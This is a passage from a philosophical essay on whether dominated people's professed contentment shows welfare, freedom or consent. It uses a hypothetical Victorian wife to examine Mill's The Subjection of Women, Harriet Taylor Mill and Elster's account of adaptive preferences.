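# Apparent contentment under domination and adaptive preferences, from Mill to contemporary feminism

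## What it means for dominated people to seem content

People who live under another person's power often say that they are content, and moral and political philosophers have long asked how much weight to give such statements. John Stuart Mill addressed the question in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) because defenders of a husband's legal authority argued that wives accepted it willingly. He answered that their upbringing had trained them to accept it. More recent philosophers and economists have mostly discussed the problem in terms of *adaptive preferences*, meaning preferences that have shifted to fit a restricted set of options. The stock example, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* and elsewhere, is Jon Elster's fox, who finds that he cannot reach some grapes and decides that he does not want them.

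### One wife, four histories

Ellen is a hypothetical wife in England in 1865. Her husband controls her money, decides where the family lives and can go to court to get her back if she leaves. He has never used these powers against her. He is affectionate, asks her opinion and usually follows it. When a visitor asks Ellen how she finds her life, she says she is content.

Her legal position was the ordinary one. The women's rights campaigner Barbara Leigh Smith explained in *A Brief Summary, in Plain Language, of the Most Important Laws* (1856) that a husband owned his wife's earnings and, unless a settlement protected it, her personal property. He also had legal custody of their children and a right to his wife's person, and she could make almost no contract except as his agent. An act of 1857 let husbands divorce for adultery alone but, according to a University of St Andrews summary of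 Victorian marriage law, required wives to prove adultery made worse by cruelty, desertion or a similar wrong. Parliament did not let wives in general keep what they earned until 1870.

At least four histories could explain Ellen's answer. In *endorsement*, she has thought about other lives and would choose this one even if every profession, an independent income and an easy divorce were open to her. In *adaptation*, she once wanted to be a doctor, but in her country medicine was, as Smith put it, closed to women in fact whether or not it was closed in law. Because she couldn't act on the wish, it faded, and she doesn't miss it now. (Some authors also count women in whom lifelong habit kept the wish from ever forming.) In *compromise*, she still wants to practise medicine and knows it, but has concluded that marriage to a kind man is the best life she can actually get. In *concealment*, she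 is unhappy but says otherwise because everything she has depends on her husband's goodwill, and she doesn't want to risk losing it by complaining.

Real people will combine these histories. A woman may hide a wish at first and later lose it. Ellen may not even know which history is hers. Elster thought of adaptation as a process that happens without a person's awareness, and if he is right, adaptation and endorsement could feel the same to her.

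*Acquiescence* is going along with an arrangement without open protest, whatever the reason, and Ellen acquiesces in all four histories. *Contentment* is sincere satisfaction with one's situation. Ellen has it under endorsement and adaptation and lacks it under concealment. Compromise is harder to classify, because she is satisfied with her choice given her options but dissatisfied with the options themselves. She could naturally say "I am content" to report her satisfaction with the choice without mentioning her dissatisfaction with the options.

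A *preference* is something else again. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) it is a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Ellen prefers X to Y". Contentment has no Y in it. To know what Ellen prefers, the visitor would have to ask what she is comparing her life with, and in particular whether the comparison stays inside her *option set*, the courses of action actually open to her. It need not. People have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which prize to win in a lottery. Let M be staying in this marriage, L leaving it (without her children, and with few means of support) and D a life as a doctor. Only M and L are in her option set. If ≻ means "ranks above", the histories might look like this:

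| History | Her ranking | Is she satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | M ≻ D ≻ L | Yes |
| Adaptation | Once D ≻ M ≻ L, now M ≻ D ≻ L | Yes |
| Compromise | D ≻ M ≻ L | With her choice, but not with her options |
| Concealment | D ≻ M ≻ L | No |

Every row ranks M above L, so Ellen stays in all of them. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices and dropping all reference to states of mind. Most economists have not gone that far, and Ellen's case shows one thing they would lose if they did. An observer who knew only her choices between M and L could not tell the four cases apart. Her words would not help much either if the observer treated them as just more behaviour, because she says the same thing each time. The rankings also leave out some differences between the cases. Endorsement and adaptation end in the same ranking and differ only in how Ellen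 reached it. Compromise and concealment also share a ranking, but differ in how she feels about it and what she dares to say.

### Whether she is well off

The answer depends partly on what welfare is, and the encyclopedia's entry on preferences distinguishes three views. On the material view, welfare consists of things like food, shelter and healthcare. Ellen lives in the same house in all four histories, so on this view she is equally well off in each. On the wish-based view, a person is better off the more of her wishes come true. On the mental-state view, welfare is happiness, satisfaction or something similar.

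Endorsement scores well on all three. Concealment scores badly on the last two, however good the house. Adaptation is the problem, because it scores just as well as endorsement. Ellen's remaining wishes have come true, and she is happy. Critics of the mental-state view object that it gives no grounds for objecting to arrangements in which people are happy in spite of oppression or deprivation. The wish-based view seems open to much the same complaint, since one way to satisfy all of a person's wishes is to make sure she has fewer.

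Defenders of the wish-based view can respond by counting only the preferences a person would have after careful thought. For Richard Arneson, these are the preferences she would have after thorough deliberation, with full relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Under endorsement, Ellen's preference for her marriage presumably survives this test. Under adaptation, it is hard to say. Full information about medicine might bring the old wish back, or she might take in all the facts and find that at forty she no longer cares. It is hard to work out what anyone's ideally considered preferences would be, and if somebody else decides which of Ellen's wishes are the real ones, that person has started to manage her life, which is roughly what her husband is already entitled to do.

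Compromise also calls for a mixed verdict, but a more practical one. Ellen is worse off than she would be as a doctor and better off than she would be in any other life now open to her. A reformer who noticed only the first fact might try to get her out of the marriage without opening the medical schools, which would move her from M to L, the outcome she ranks last. Her statement that she is content is good evidence against doing that, but poor evidence that her options are adequate.

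### Whether she is free

*Domination* here means being subject to another person's power to interfere at will, whether or not that person uses it. The idea comes from neorepublican political theorists, chiefly Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner. Pettit's definition, which *Does a Mugger Dominate?* reproduces, is that one person has dominating power over another to the extent that he has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. The neorepublicans were arguing with Isaiah Berlin's account of liberty as the absence of interference. On Berlin's account, Ellen's husband hardly reduces her freedom, because he leaves her alone (though the law that keeps her from her own earnings does interfere). The neorepublicans hold that he makes her unfree simply by having the power to interfere.

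This definition does not mention Ellen's state of mind, so she is equally dominated in all four histories. Her husband's kindness makes no difference either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), neorepublicans require that a free person be protected even in the possible cases where others decide that they would like to interfere. The definition needs a limit, because any crowd of strangers could gang up on anyone, and if that possibility were enough, everybody would always be dominated and the word would be useless as a complaint. Neorepublicans have worked on where to draw the line, but Ellen's husband clearly counts as dominating her, because the law already gives him the power to interfere without anyone else's help. The encyclopedia lists the power of men over women in patriarchal societies, alongside slavery and tyranny, among the standard examples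 that a theory of domination has to account for.

Victorian reformers made a similar point without using the same terms. Smith reported that supporters of the marriage laws defended them by saying that men of good feeling never acted on them. She agreed, but replied that a woman should not have to depend on men's good feeling for simple justice. Mill granted that there could be "great happiness, and great affection" under the absolute government of a good man, but pointed out that men did not have to prove they were good before marrying. He also suspected that restraint alone could produce devotion, because he thought people feel some of their strongest gratitude towards those who could crush them and choose not to. If so, the power that the visitor is wondering about may have produced some of Ellen's contentment.

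Freedom also has an inner side, and there the histories do differ. *Autonomy* is governing oneself by motives and values that are one's own. Philosophers disagree about what makes a motive one's own. On a *procedural theory*, any preference can qualify, whatever its content, if the person formed or endorsed it in the right way. On a *substantive theory*, some preferences, attitudes or circumstances rule autonomy out; servility is the usual example.

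Uma Narayan has a permissive test: a choice is autonomous if the person is a normal adult with no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody literally coerces her. Ellen passes under endorsement, adaptation and compromise, and under concealment it depends on what exactly she is afraid of. Marina Oshana's test is stricter. It requires actual power and authority over the choices that shape one's life, and Ellen fails it in all four cases. John Christman's procedural test falls in between and is the most sensitive to her history. Under this test, she is autonomous only if she would not feel alienated from her desire when she reflected on how she came to have it. Suppose the adapted Ellen learns that she stopped wanting to be a doctor because she could not become one. Christman would count her as autonomous if she shrugged at this, but not if it made her furious.

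A less contented woman can therefore be more autonomous than a more contented one. If Ellen is compromising, she sees her situation clearly, knows what she wants and chooses the best available option. If she has adapted, she is happier, but her preference is less certain to be her own, which is why Elster held that adaptation undermines autonomy. If she is concealing her wishes, they may be entirely her own, but she has no safe way to voice them or act on them.

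### Whether she has agreed

*Consent* is an act of agreement that gives another person a right or permission he would otherwise lack, and it counts only under certain conditions. In Massimo Renzo's *Defective Normative Powers*, a man late for a flight asks to borrow a friend's car. When she says yes, she waives her right that he not take it, and he is no longer obliged not to. If he had driven off without asking, then on the ordinary view he would have had no permission, even if she would have been delighted to lend him the car. Her delight would not give him permission afterwards either. As Dougherty notes in *Consent* (2021), philosophers dispute whether giving consent requires outward behaviour or only a mental attitude. But even an inner act of giving permission would differ from being pleased with how one's life has gone.

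The philosopher A. John Simmons distinguishes two easily confused senses of "consent". It can mean an attitude of approval, or an act that changes who has a right to what. People can consent in the second sense without approving, for instance because they are embarrassed to be the only person objecting. Ellen's remark to the visitor, made years after the wedding, expresses approval at most and gives her husband no new rights.

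Ellen's long silence is not tacit consent in any of the four histories, including endorsement, although silence sometimes is. Simmons imagines a company chairman who announces that the board will meet on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, and the members have tacitly consented. The summary *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* lists his conditions: it must be clear to people that their consent is in question, they must have a definite period in which to object and know when it ends, objecting must be reasonably easy, and the consequences of objecting must not be extremely bad for them. If board members could object only by cutting off an arm at the elbow, their silence would not show that they consented. Nobody has asked Ellen for objections, and she could lose the children if she left.

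Even endorsement, where Ellen would have agreed to her life if she had had every alternative, does not amount to consent. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), Simmons argues that hypothetical agreement of this sort is mostly not consent. He makes an exception for people who would have consented had they been able to, such as an unconscious patient who needs treatment. Ellen is awake and anyone could ask her, so the exception does not cover her. The claim that she would have chosen this life may be true and important, but it is a claim about her welfare, namely that the life suits her.

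That leaves Ellen's wedding vow, which was an express act and is the best candidate for her consent. Simmons holds that such an act binds only if the person knows the crucial facts, intends to consent, is competent and acts voluntarily, and if the content of the agreement is acceptable. The vow is most likely to meet these conditions in the endorsement case. Even then it could fail the last one, since most legal systems refuse to enforce an agreement to become a slave, and Mill thought a wife's legal position was close to slavery. In the adaptation case, it is unclear how much Ellen knew about other lives and how far her upbringing had determined her choice. In the compromise case, she knew exactly what she was doing, but the vow may not have been voluntary, because Simmons thinks exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage can undermine voluntariness, as coercion does. In the concealment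 case, the answer depends on how she felt when she married. If she was already afraid to refuse at the altar, the vow was worth little as consent. If she married gladly and regrets it now, she may well have consented then, but the law gives her almost no way to withdraw that consent.

To decide how much weight to give Ellen's answer, the visitor therefore has to ask whether she is well off, whether she is free, and whether she has agreed. The visitor cannot infer the answer to one of these questions from the answer to another.

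## Mill's case that women's acquiescence was not consent

Defenders of husbands' authority in the 1860s did not separate these questions. In chapter 1 of *The Subjection of Women*, Mill compares men's rule over women with slavery, feudal lordship and absolute monarchy, then imagines an opponent who treats women's silence as contentment and their contentment as consent. The opponent replies that those systems rested on force, whereas women accept men's rule voluntarily, make no complaint and are "consenting parties to it".

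Mill wrote the book in 1861. According to Stefan Collini's introduction to *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI* (1984), he held it back until the campaign for women's suffrage had made readers more receptive. In what looks like a generous concession, he agreed to treat custom and general feeling as conclusive against him unless he could show that they had some source other than being right or, in his legal metaphor, "that my judge has been tampered with". He therefore had to show that wives would have seemed content whether or not the arrangement was good for them, but he did not have to prove that they were miserable.

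### From petitions to willing slaves

Mill first replies that a great many women did not accept men's rule. Growing numbers had protested in print since women had first been able to publish, and thousands had recently petitioned Parliament for the vote. Mill himself presented the first mass petition, in 1866 (Phillips 2019). Other women were demanding the same education and professions as men, and similar protests had begun in France, Italy, Switzerland and Russia. An opponent could still say that most women accepted men's rule, and Mill doesn't really contest that. He says that nobody can know how many women silently have the same wishes as the protesters, and that many more would have them if they were not brought up to repress such wishes as improper. The silent women have Ellen's history of concealment, but those whose upbringing kept the wish from forming are closer to adaptation, and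 Mill needs a separate argument to show that there are many of them.

Mill also thinks the opponent has misunderstood the complaints that women do make. He holds that people who live under a long-established power never begin by attacking the power itself, only its abuse. When Simon de Montfort summoned deputies of the commons to Parliament in the thirteenth century, they wanted relief from arbitrary taxes and from the king's officers. Even the most ambitious of them did not imagine that an elected assembly might make and destroy ministries. Women in Mill's day complained constantly about bad husbands, and he took this to be the normal first complaint of a subject class. The philosopher Julia Annas points out in *Mill and the Subjection of Women* (1977) that this analogy assumes a very large social change will follow the pattern of earlier ones and that no irrational or destructive movement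 will block it, and Mill could not have foreseen what fascism would do to women's rights.

Wives complained even of their own husbands less often than they were ill-treated, because complaining was dangerous. Mill says that wives and children were the only proven victims whom the law put back under the physical power of the person who had hurt them. A wife who did go to court in a moment of anger usually then disclosed as little as she could and begged the authorities to let her husband off. Mill adds in chapter 2 that prosecutions would keep failing for lack of a witness until a husband's conviction entitled his wife to a divorce or at least a separation. A count of complaints would therefore understate ill treatment, probably most in the worst marriages.

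The more ambitious part of Mill's reply concerns women who are sincerely willing, rather than those who are unhappy and say little. Most masters want work from their slaves and can get it through fear. Men want affection from women as well as obedience, so they want a wife to be "not a forced slave but a willing one". Fear cannot make her willing, so men "turned the whole force of education" to that purpose. Girls learn from their earliest years that a woman's ideal character is the opposite of a man's and consists in yielding to the control of others. Moralists tell them that living for others is their duty, and sentimental writers tell them that it is their nature.

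Mill argues that a girl's circumstances reinforce her education. Women and men are attracted to each other, a wife depends on her husband for every privilege and pleasure she has, and a woman can generally get social standing, or anything else people strive for, only through a man. Given all this, Mill says, it would be a miracle if being attractive to men had not become the "polar star" of girls' education. Men then exploited their advantage by presenting meekness as an essential part of sexual attractiveness. On this account nobody has to threaten the girl into meekness. It is enough that she wants love, comfort and a position in the world, as most people do, and notices how women get them.

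Marriage also isolated wives from one another. Each lived in closer intimacy with her husband than with other wives, could not organise with them, and had strong reasons to keep his favour. Mill observed that in ordinary political struggles the authorities buy off some leaders and frighten others, but he thought every wife was in "a chronic state of bribery and intimidation combined".

### Plebeians, a hot-house and a bribed witness

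Mill uses a thought experiment to answer a defender of the marriage laws who might accept most of this but still say that women are submissive by nature and that their schooling only reinforces this. He imagines that every young plebeian, or Roman commoner, had been raised with the single aim of winning the personal favour of some patrician, or nobleman. Those who succeeded would gain a place in the patrician's house and a share of his affections, and the most gifted could hope for the most desirable patricians. "A wall of brass" would then shut them off from every interest that did not centre on their patron. Mill suggests that plebeians and patricians would now seem as different as women and men do, and that nearly everyone would believe the difference was a fact of human nature.

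The example works only on a reader who agrees that plebeians and patricians were born much alike. Such a reader has to attribute any servility in the imagined plebeians to their training, and so has to accept that similar training would be enough to explain servility in women. This does not show that training is the whole explanation, because two causes can each be enough to produce the same result.

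Mill also uses the image of a hot-house plant to argue that men mistake their own influence on women for women's "nature". A gardener keeps half of a tree in a vapour bath and the other half in the snow. Some shoots grow luxuriantly, while others are stunted or die. The gardener forgets what he has done, believes that the tree grows like this by itself, and thinks it would die if he stopped. Men have likewise forced the growth of some of women's capacities, for their own benefit and pleasure, and stunted others. Mill compares this mistake with the habit of calling the Irish naturally idle because a tenant deep in debt to his landlord does not work hard. An observer could infer that a difference between the sexes is natural, he says, only after subtracting everything that education or circumstances might explain, and nobody knew enough about how circumstances form character to do that.

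Mill doubted that women's own accounts could solve this problem. Women had given little testimony about themselves, he says, and it was "mostly suborned", or improperly obtained, as when someone bribes a witness. Women who wrote for the public depended on men for their success, and few dared to say what men did not want to hear. He thought that unmarried women often wrote to improve their chances of finding a husband. Even a woman who reported her feelings truthfully could be mostly repeating what she had been taught, because her sentiments contained little personal observation.

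A husband was poorly placed to learn more in private. Mill thought that when one person has authority over another, the two cannot fully confide in each other, even if they love each other: "Though nothing may be intentionally withheld, much is not shown." His example is a father who loves his son but doesn't know sides of the boy's character that the boy's friends know well. A wife has more reason to hold back than a son, because she has been taught that it is her duty to let her husband see nothing disagreeable. Ellen's kind husband may therefore be less able than anyone else to confirm that she is content.

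### Hobson's choice, and laws that enforce a preference

Mill calls women's choice to marry Hobson's choice, between the thing on offer and nothing. No law obliged women to marry, but society had closed almost every other respectable way of living. Men said that marriage and motherhood were women's natural vocation, yet they behaved as though women would avoid it if they had any alternative. Mill compares these men with the defenders of impressment, the practice of forcing men into the navy, who argued that the country must have sailors and that sailors would not enlist unless forced. The retort is that the navy should first pay sailors what their labour is worth. Similarly, men who close off women's alternatives seem to admit that they have not made marriage attractive enough.

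A young woman who accepted a proposal in 1865 showed at most that she preferred marriage to a single life without a profession. She might have ranked life as a doctor above marriage or between the two, so even if every woman had married, that would be no evidence of which ranking women held. An observer could learn still less from her choice between suitors. Mill remarks in chapter 2 that when a woman is allowed nothing but servitude, the "free choice of servitude" is the only relief, though a most insufficient one, and that English law refused her even that by letting her try only once.

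Harriet Taylor Mill had already given the sharpest version of the argument in *Enfranchisement of Women* (1851). She collaborated with Mill for some twenty years and married him that year. Readers took the essay for his work. According to the Worcester Women's History Project's *Harriet Taylor, "Enfranchisement of Women"*, that mistake gave the women's movement an immediate claim to intellectual respectability. This suggests that a man's testimony carried more weight than a woman's. Mill later said that the essay was hers, and most scholars agree.

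Taylor Mill considers the claim that women do not want emancipation and supposes, for argument's sake, that it is entirely true. It would then equally justify the seclusion of women in Asia who took pride in it and were shocked to hear of women who received male visitors, a conclusion few of her English readers would have accepted. She then asks why anyone needs a law to keep women dependent if they prefer dependence, since no legislator has ever thought it necessary to compel people to follow their inclinations. She concludes that people who insist on the law must suspect that the preference is "merely apparent" and arises because women have no choice.

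This is a very good argument against the laws, but a weaker argument that women's preference is merely apparent. A rule that keeps women out of medicine affects only those who would practise it, so anyone who thinks the rule necessary must believe that such women exist. But there may be few of them. Most people have no desire to steal, and a law against theft does not show that their honesty is merely apparent. A law against theft is justified because theft has a victim, and the laws against women lack that justification. Taylor Mill considers the most likely victims. She answers the worry about neglected children by saying that most men's occupations keep them out of Parliament without any law to exclude them, and that a real incompatibility "will take care of itself". She answers the worry about men's wages by saying that even if a couple together earned only what the man now earned alone,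 the woman would rise from a servant to a partner. If these replies are right, the contentment of most women is no reason to restrain the rest, even if that contentment is real.

### The cause, the evidence and the test

Mill does not separate three points, each of which could be right or wrong independently of the others. His causal claim is that women's education, their dependence, and having to pursue their ambitions through men made them willing to accept their position. His evidential claim is that willingness produced this way is very weak evidence of whether the arrangement suits women. He also proposes testing whether it does by removing the barriers and seeing what women choose.

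The evidential claim can survive a good deal of doubt about the causal one. What matters is how likely a wife would be to say "I am content" if the arrangement did not suit her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of wives whom it suits would say so, and that training and fear would lead 80 per cent of the others to say the same. A visitor who starts with even odds and hears Ellen say that she is content should then put the probability that her marriage suits her at

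0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

Her answer has barely moved the visitor's estimate from 50 per cent. Interviewing a thousand more wives would not help much, because if the same upbringing shaped all their answers, they are nowhere near a thousand independent pieces of evidence. To get this result, Mill needs only the premise that training and fear would keep most discontented wives from saying they were discontented, which is more modest than the claim that training explains everything about women.

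Mill concludes that women should decide for themselves, rather than have some better-informed person decide for them. He says that the only way to find out what people can do is to let them try, and that nobody else can discover what will make them happy. Taylor Mill had likewise written that nobody can ascertain a person's proper sphere "without complete liberty of choice". Mill points out that nobody needs a law reserving the blacksmith's trade for men with strong arms, since men with weak arms can earn more at something else. If women are naturally more inclined to some occupations, he argues, free competition will show it. He asks only that society stop favouring men. Opening the professions is therefore both the experiment and the reform, so reformers don't have to wait for the result before starting.

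It is harder to say when the experiment has begun. When a law opens the medical schools to women, the first women who could apply have already had the upbringing that Mill describes. Mill recognised this in chapter 2, where he writes that institutions, books and education go on "training human beings for the old, long after the new has come". Yet Phillips finds that he would not have worried if, after the reforms, most women still took being a wife and mother as their main role in life. She thinks he pays so much attention to men as masters, and to the laws that support them, that he understates how far gender norms lead people to subject themselves. If Mill is right about the effects of upbringing, the choices of the first free generation are only a little better as evidence than those of their mothers, and the experiment takes several generations.

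### What is wrong with satisfied dependence

Suppose that Ellen's contentment is sincere and that her husband manages everything well. Mill was a utilitarian, who judged laws and institutions by the happiness they produce, so his grounds for objecting to her case are not obvious. Annas thinks that he has no utilitarian objection. She reserves "utilitarian" for arguments that appeal to the desires people actually have. A utilitarian in this sense must count men's desire for an obedient wife and the desires of women who are happy to obey, both of which Mill plainly wants to discount.

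In chapter 4, however, Mill gives a reason that is at least about happiness. He ranks freedom immediately after food and clothing among human wants, and says people overlook this because they judge others by a different standard than themselves. When a man hears others complain that they have no say in their own affairs, he asks what actual harm they have suffered, and if they can't name any he dismisses them as querulous. But if somebody set a tutor over him who managed his interests perfectly, he would consider his exclusion from the decisions the greatest grievance, and would not even ask about mismanagement. Mill thinks the citizens of a free country would likewise refuse good government if they had no say in it. If independence is itself an ingredient of happiness, a wife whose husband manages everything well still lacks that ingredient.

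This argument has a gap when applied to contented wives, because the man with the tutor minds and Ellen doesn't. In response, Mill asks his male reader to remember the end of boyhood, when he left the control of elders who loved him, and whether he did not feel "twice as much alive", as if he had taken off a heavy weight. A boy can be content at home and discover only afterwards what he was missing, so contentment before a change is compatible with a large gain from it. Mill also claims that people who cannot run their own lives try to run other people's, and he traces both this and women's supposed passion for dress and display to a suppressed wish for independence. The comparison with boyhood is much the better argument, because most of his readers had lived through that change, whereas a determined person could call almost any behaviour a thwarted love of liberty.

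Mill also argues that, after disease, poverty and guilt, nothing spoils the enjoyment of life so much as having no worthy outlet for one's abilities. He admits that caring for a family generally provides one while it lasts. But some women never have a family, and others lose their children or see them grow up and leave. Mill compares these women with businessmen who retire in comfort and sink into boredom, melancholy and early death. His argument doesn't apply to Ellen while her children are small, but it will in fifteen years.

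All of this assumes that women want freedom as men do, although Mill had denied in chapter 1 that anyone could know the nature of the sexes. Some critics have called it incoherent to hold both positions, and others have replied that Mill is easy to defend. G. W. Smith (2000), in *J. S. Mill on What We Don't Know About Women*, thinks that the defence was too easy. Perhaps Mill only needs to put the burden of proof on people who claim that subordination is good for women. Smith objects that Mill must still suppose that women resemble men in the relevant respects, which conflicts with his claim that no one can know their nature.

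Mill can answer part of this. He mainly denies that anyone knows how the sexes differ by nature, and he can assume that women share a very widespread human want without claiming to know of any difference. His claim that dependence has "distorted" women's character is harder to defend if it means that their character would otherwise have been different. He knows that women's treatment has encouraged some traits and suppressed others, but he does not know what their character would have been without it.

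Mill worked for the East India Company from the age of seventeen, and Phillips notes that he favoured "a vigorous despotism" for peoples he judged not yet ready to govern themselves. She finds it striking that he rejected this reasoning when husbands used it but accepted it from an empire. This exception damages his case for women's equality, because a husband could say that his wife was not ready either, and could quote Mill's own account of what subjection had done to women's minds.

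### Could the argument ever lose?

Mill takes women's protests as evidence of what women want but attributes their professed happiness to their education, so it seems that nothing a woman could say would count against him. Annas comes close to this objection when she writes that he does not give women's present desires their weight but has them "explained away". She adds that his view of what women would want without their training may well be true, but it is "not a datum of experience".

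Mill is partly justified in treating protest and assent differently. A wife took a risk by protesting but not by assenting, and people generally give more weight to testimony that is risky to give. In the invented example, if 10 per cent of the wives whom the arrangement suited would complain, and 20 per cent of the others, a complaint should lower the visitor's estimate of the chance that the marriage suits her from 50 per cent to about 33 per cent. Assent moved it by only three points. But the size of the drop depends on how often women complain for other reasons, such as a quarrel with one particular husband, and Mill does not ask how often they do. He therefore should not assume that protest always expresses women's nature.

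When an opponent offers women's assent as proof that they consent, Mill only has to show that the proof is bad. He does not have to know whether women truly consent, and they may. He makes this modest claim when he asks people not to treat the question as already settled. He goes further when he predicts that few women capable of anything else would choose marriage on its existing terms if they had other honourable ways to live. That prediction has to be open to being proved wrong.

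The test was supposed to make Mill's claim refutable, but he faces a dilemma over how to run it. If he requires only the removal of legal barriers, his claim could be refuted within a generation, but he would be ignoring his own account of training. If he requires every trace of the old training to disappear first, he can postpone refutation forever. The best solution is to look at the direction of change. If training and fear explain assent, women should become less willing to accept subordination as their education improves, as they gain incomes of their own and as complaint becomes safer. Mill commits himself to something like this in chapter 4, where he expects the feeling of a wasted life to become more frequent as women become more cultivated. If educated women with secure incomes were just as happy to obey as poor and dependent ones, that would be strong evidence against his causal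 claim.

Taylor Mill had already noticed in 1851 that successful women writers, who were better educated than most women, made a show of disclaiming any desire for equality. She explained that they owed their success to men's good opinion and said what men would like to hear. She may well have been right. But if uneducated women assent out of habit and educated women out of self-interest, then it is fair to charge that no evidence could count against the argument, unless somebody can say in advance which women's assent would be credible. The natural candidate is a woman who has a serious education, her own money and nothing to gain from pleasing men, but few women in England at the time fit that description.

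### Why Mill expected most wives to keep house

Near the end of chapter 2, Mill seems to assume he knows what women would choose, although he has argued that nobody can know this. He says that where a family lives on earnings, the most suitable arrangement is generally for the man to earn the income and the wife to manage the household spending. Even "in an otherwise just state of things", he does not think it desirable for wives to contribute to the family income. In his view, a woman who marries chooses managing a household and raising children as the first call on her efforts, as a man chooses a profession.

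Annas calls Mill's position "timid and reformist at best". She asks how women's education can be a serious matter if everyone expects most women not to use it. In her view, Mill wavers between two kinds of argument. A reformist says that many women want what men have and could make good use of it. A radical admits that most women lack ambition, but blames the system that brought them up and thinks their present state shows little about what they could be. Mill argues as a radical in chapter 1, but in chapter 3 he recommends women for public office partly because of their practical intuition, which by his own account could easily be an artificial product of their upbringing. Annas finds the 1851 essay more coherent because Taylor Mill refuses to discuss women's special aptitudes and wants wives to earn.

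Helen McCabe reports in *Good Housekeeping* that the political theorist Susan Moller Okin made the related charge that Mill treated the traditional family, with its division of labour, as natural. McCabe cites Okin among critics who think this undermines the liberal principles on which his feminism rests.

McCabe defends Mill by reading him as describing what would be fairest while men still refuse to do housework. On her reading, he sees that three desirable things cannot then be achieved together: meeting children's needs, women doing no more than their fair share of labour, and women being able to work full-time outside the home. Mill gives up the last, because a wife who earned a wage and also did all the housework would be working what later feminists called a double day. McCabe adds that he was trying to win over men who held power and had reason not to alarm them. Her reading fits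 the text fairly well, since Mill does say that a wife who takes on paid work is seldom relieved of anything at home. But he does not say that men ought to do more there, and "an otherwise just state of things" is an odd description of a society in which they refuse to.

Mill also assumes an equal marriage contract with no duty of obedience, separation on just terms, and all honourable employments as open to women as to men. He calls the power to earn essential to the dignity of a woman without property of her own. He wants no law to enforce the usual arrangement, and he wants the "utmost latitude" for individuals, so that a married woman with an exceptional gift for some other pursuit can follow it. He can consistently predict that most wives will keep house under these conditions while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

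Mill's reforms leave in place some of the causes he gave for women's acquiescence. He would let opinion regulate whether married women work outside the home, and says that the general rule would practically bar most of them from doing so regularly. But in chapter 1, opinion was one of the main instruments of women's training. He also keeps a version of Hobson's choice, since a man can have both a profession and a family, while marriage is to be most women's profession and a woman who wants both will usually have to give one up. Earlier in chapter 2, he remarks that whichever spouse brings in the money will naturally have more say. He had listed dependence on a husband among the causes of women's willingness to obey, and his just household would restore a good part of that dependence. If a visitor asked a wife in that household whether she was content, her yes would count for more than Ellen's,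 because she could have become a doctor and could leave on fair terms, but she would still be living on her husband's earnings.

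## Elster's view that adaptation undermines autonomy

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster modelled what he called adaptive preferences on the fox in the fable of the sour grapes, first in an essay, *Sour Grapes* (1982), and then in a book of the same title (1983). The fox is almost dying of hunger but cannot reach the grapes, and he ends up not wanting them. Nobody trains him to stop wanting them, whereas Mill explained women's willingness as the result of training by others.

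Elster was arguing against utilitarians who judge arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. If somebody fences off the vineyard, such a utilitarian has to say that the fox loses nothing, because the fox thinks the grapes are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced that he will never get them, so anyone who defends the fence by citing his preference is citing an effect of the fence. Richard Holton, in a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, finds two complaints here. The first is that if wants adapted without limit, utilitarianism would give no guidance, since people would end up satisfied whatever anyone did. The second is that the fox would have done better with the grapes, however well he coped without them. A utilitarian who cares only about satisfaction will deny the second point, so Elster needs a reason to distrust the fox's preference that doesn't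 assume the grapes are good for him. His reason is that the preference is not autonomous.

### How the fox's ranking changes

Social choice theory is the formal study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. As Elster (1986) describes it, the theory takes people's preferences as given and assumes that the set of alternatives has no causal influence on them. The fox violates that assumption. Let y be eating the grapes and x going without, and let ≽ mean "ranks at least as high as". His preference for x is adaptive if

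- y ≽ x when both x and y are open to him,
- x ≻ y when y is closed, and
- neither learning nor a decision of his explains the difference.

In Ellen's case, x is her marriage and y is life as a doctor. Her preference for the marriage is adaptive if she would rank medicine at least as high as the marriage in a country where women could practise it, ranks it lower in England, and has not learned or decided anything that accounts for the difference. Medicine was closed to her all along, but she only later found out. Likewise, the fox in the fable turns against the grapes because he is convinced he can't have them, and he would do so even if he were wrong about how high he could jump.

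LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the change as a non-conscious reaction to cognitive dissonance, the painful tension of wanting something one cannot have. The change relieves this tension. Elster calls the mechanism a drive that works on a person "behind his back".

Holton points out that the fable illustrates this slightly inaccurately, because the fox also wrongly believes that the grapes are sour. He could have stopped wanting them without believing anything false. Elster himself treats wishful thinking, which alters how a person perceives her situation, as a separate process from adaptation, which alters what she wants. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2000), doubts that anyone can separate the two so cleanly, because desires have more content than Elster allows. She seems right about many cases. If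 Ellen has come to think of medicine as dreary work, it is hard to say whether her opinion or her desire changed first.

Neither version of the fox is inconsistent. Once he has stopped wanting the grapes, he should walk away. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin (1991) explains that Elster therefore works with two theories of rationality. The thin theory requires only that a person's beliefs and desires be consistent with one another and with what she does. The broad theory also sets a requirement on how they were formed, and Elster calls desires that meet it "autonomous". He thought consistency was too weak a requirement and ethical goodness too strong, so he wanted something between them. Ellen can be autonomous without wanting good things, but her desires must not be merely the product of what she cannot have.

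### Other ways to lose interest in medicine

Ellen might have stopped wanting to be a doctor in several ways that Elster does not count as adaptation. If she spent a summer helping a country doctor and discovered that she hated the work, she learned something. If she married to put medicine out of her own reach, she *precommitted* herself, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the sirens. Her preferences explain her options in this case, which is the reverse of adaptation. If her father set out to make her despise doctors, he manipulated her. And if she saw that the wish was making her miserable and worked for a year at caring about other things, as a Stoic might, she was doing what Elster calls *character planning*.

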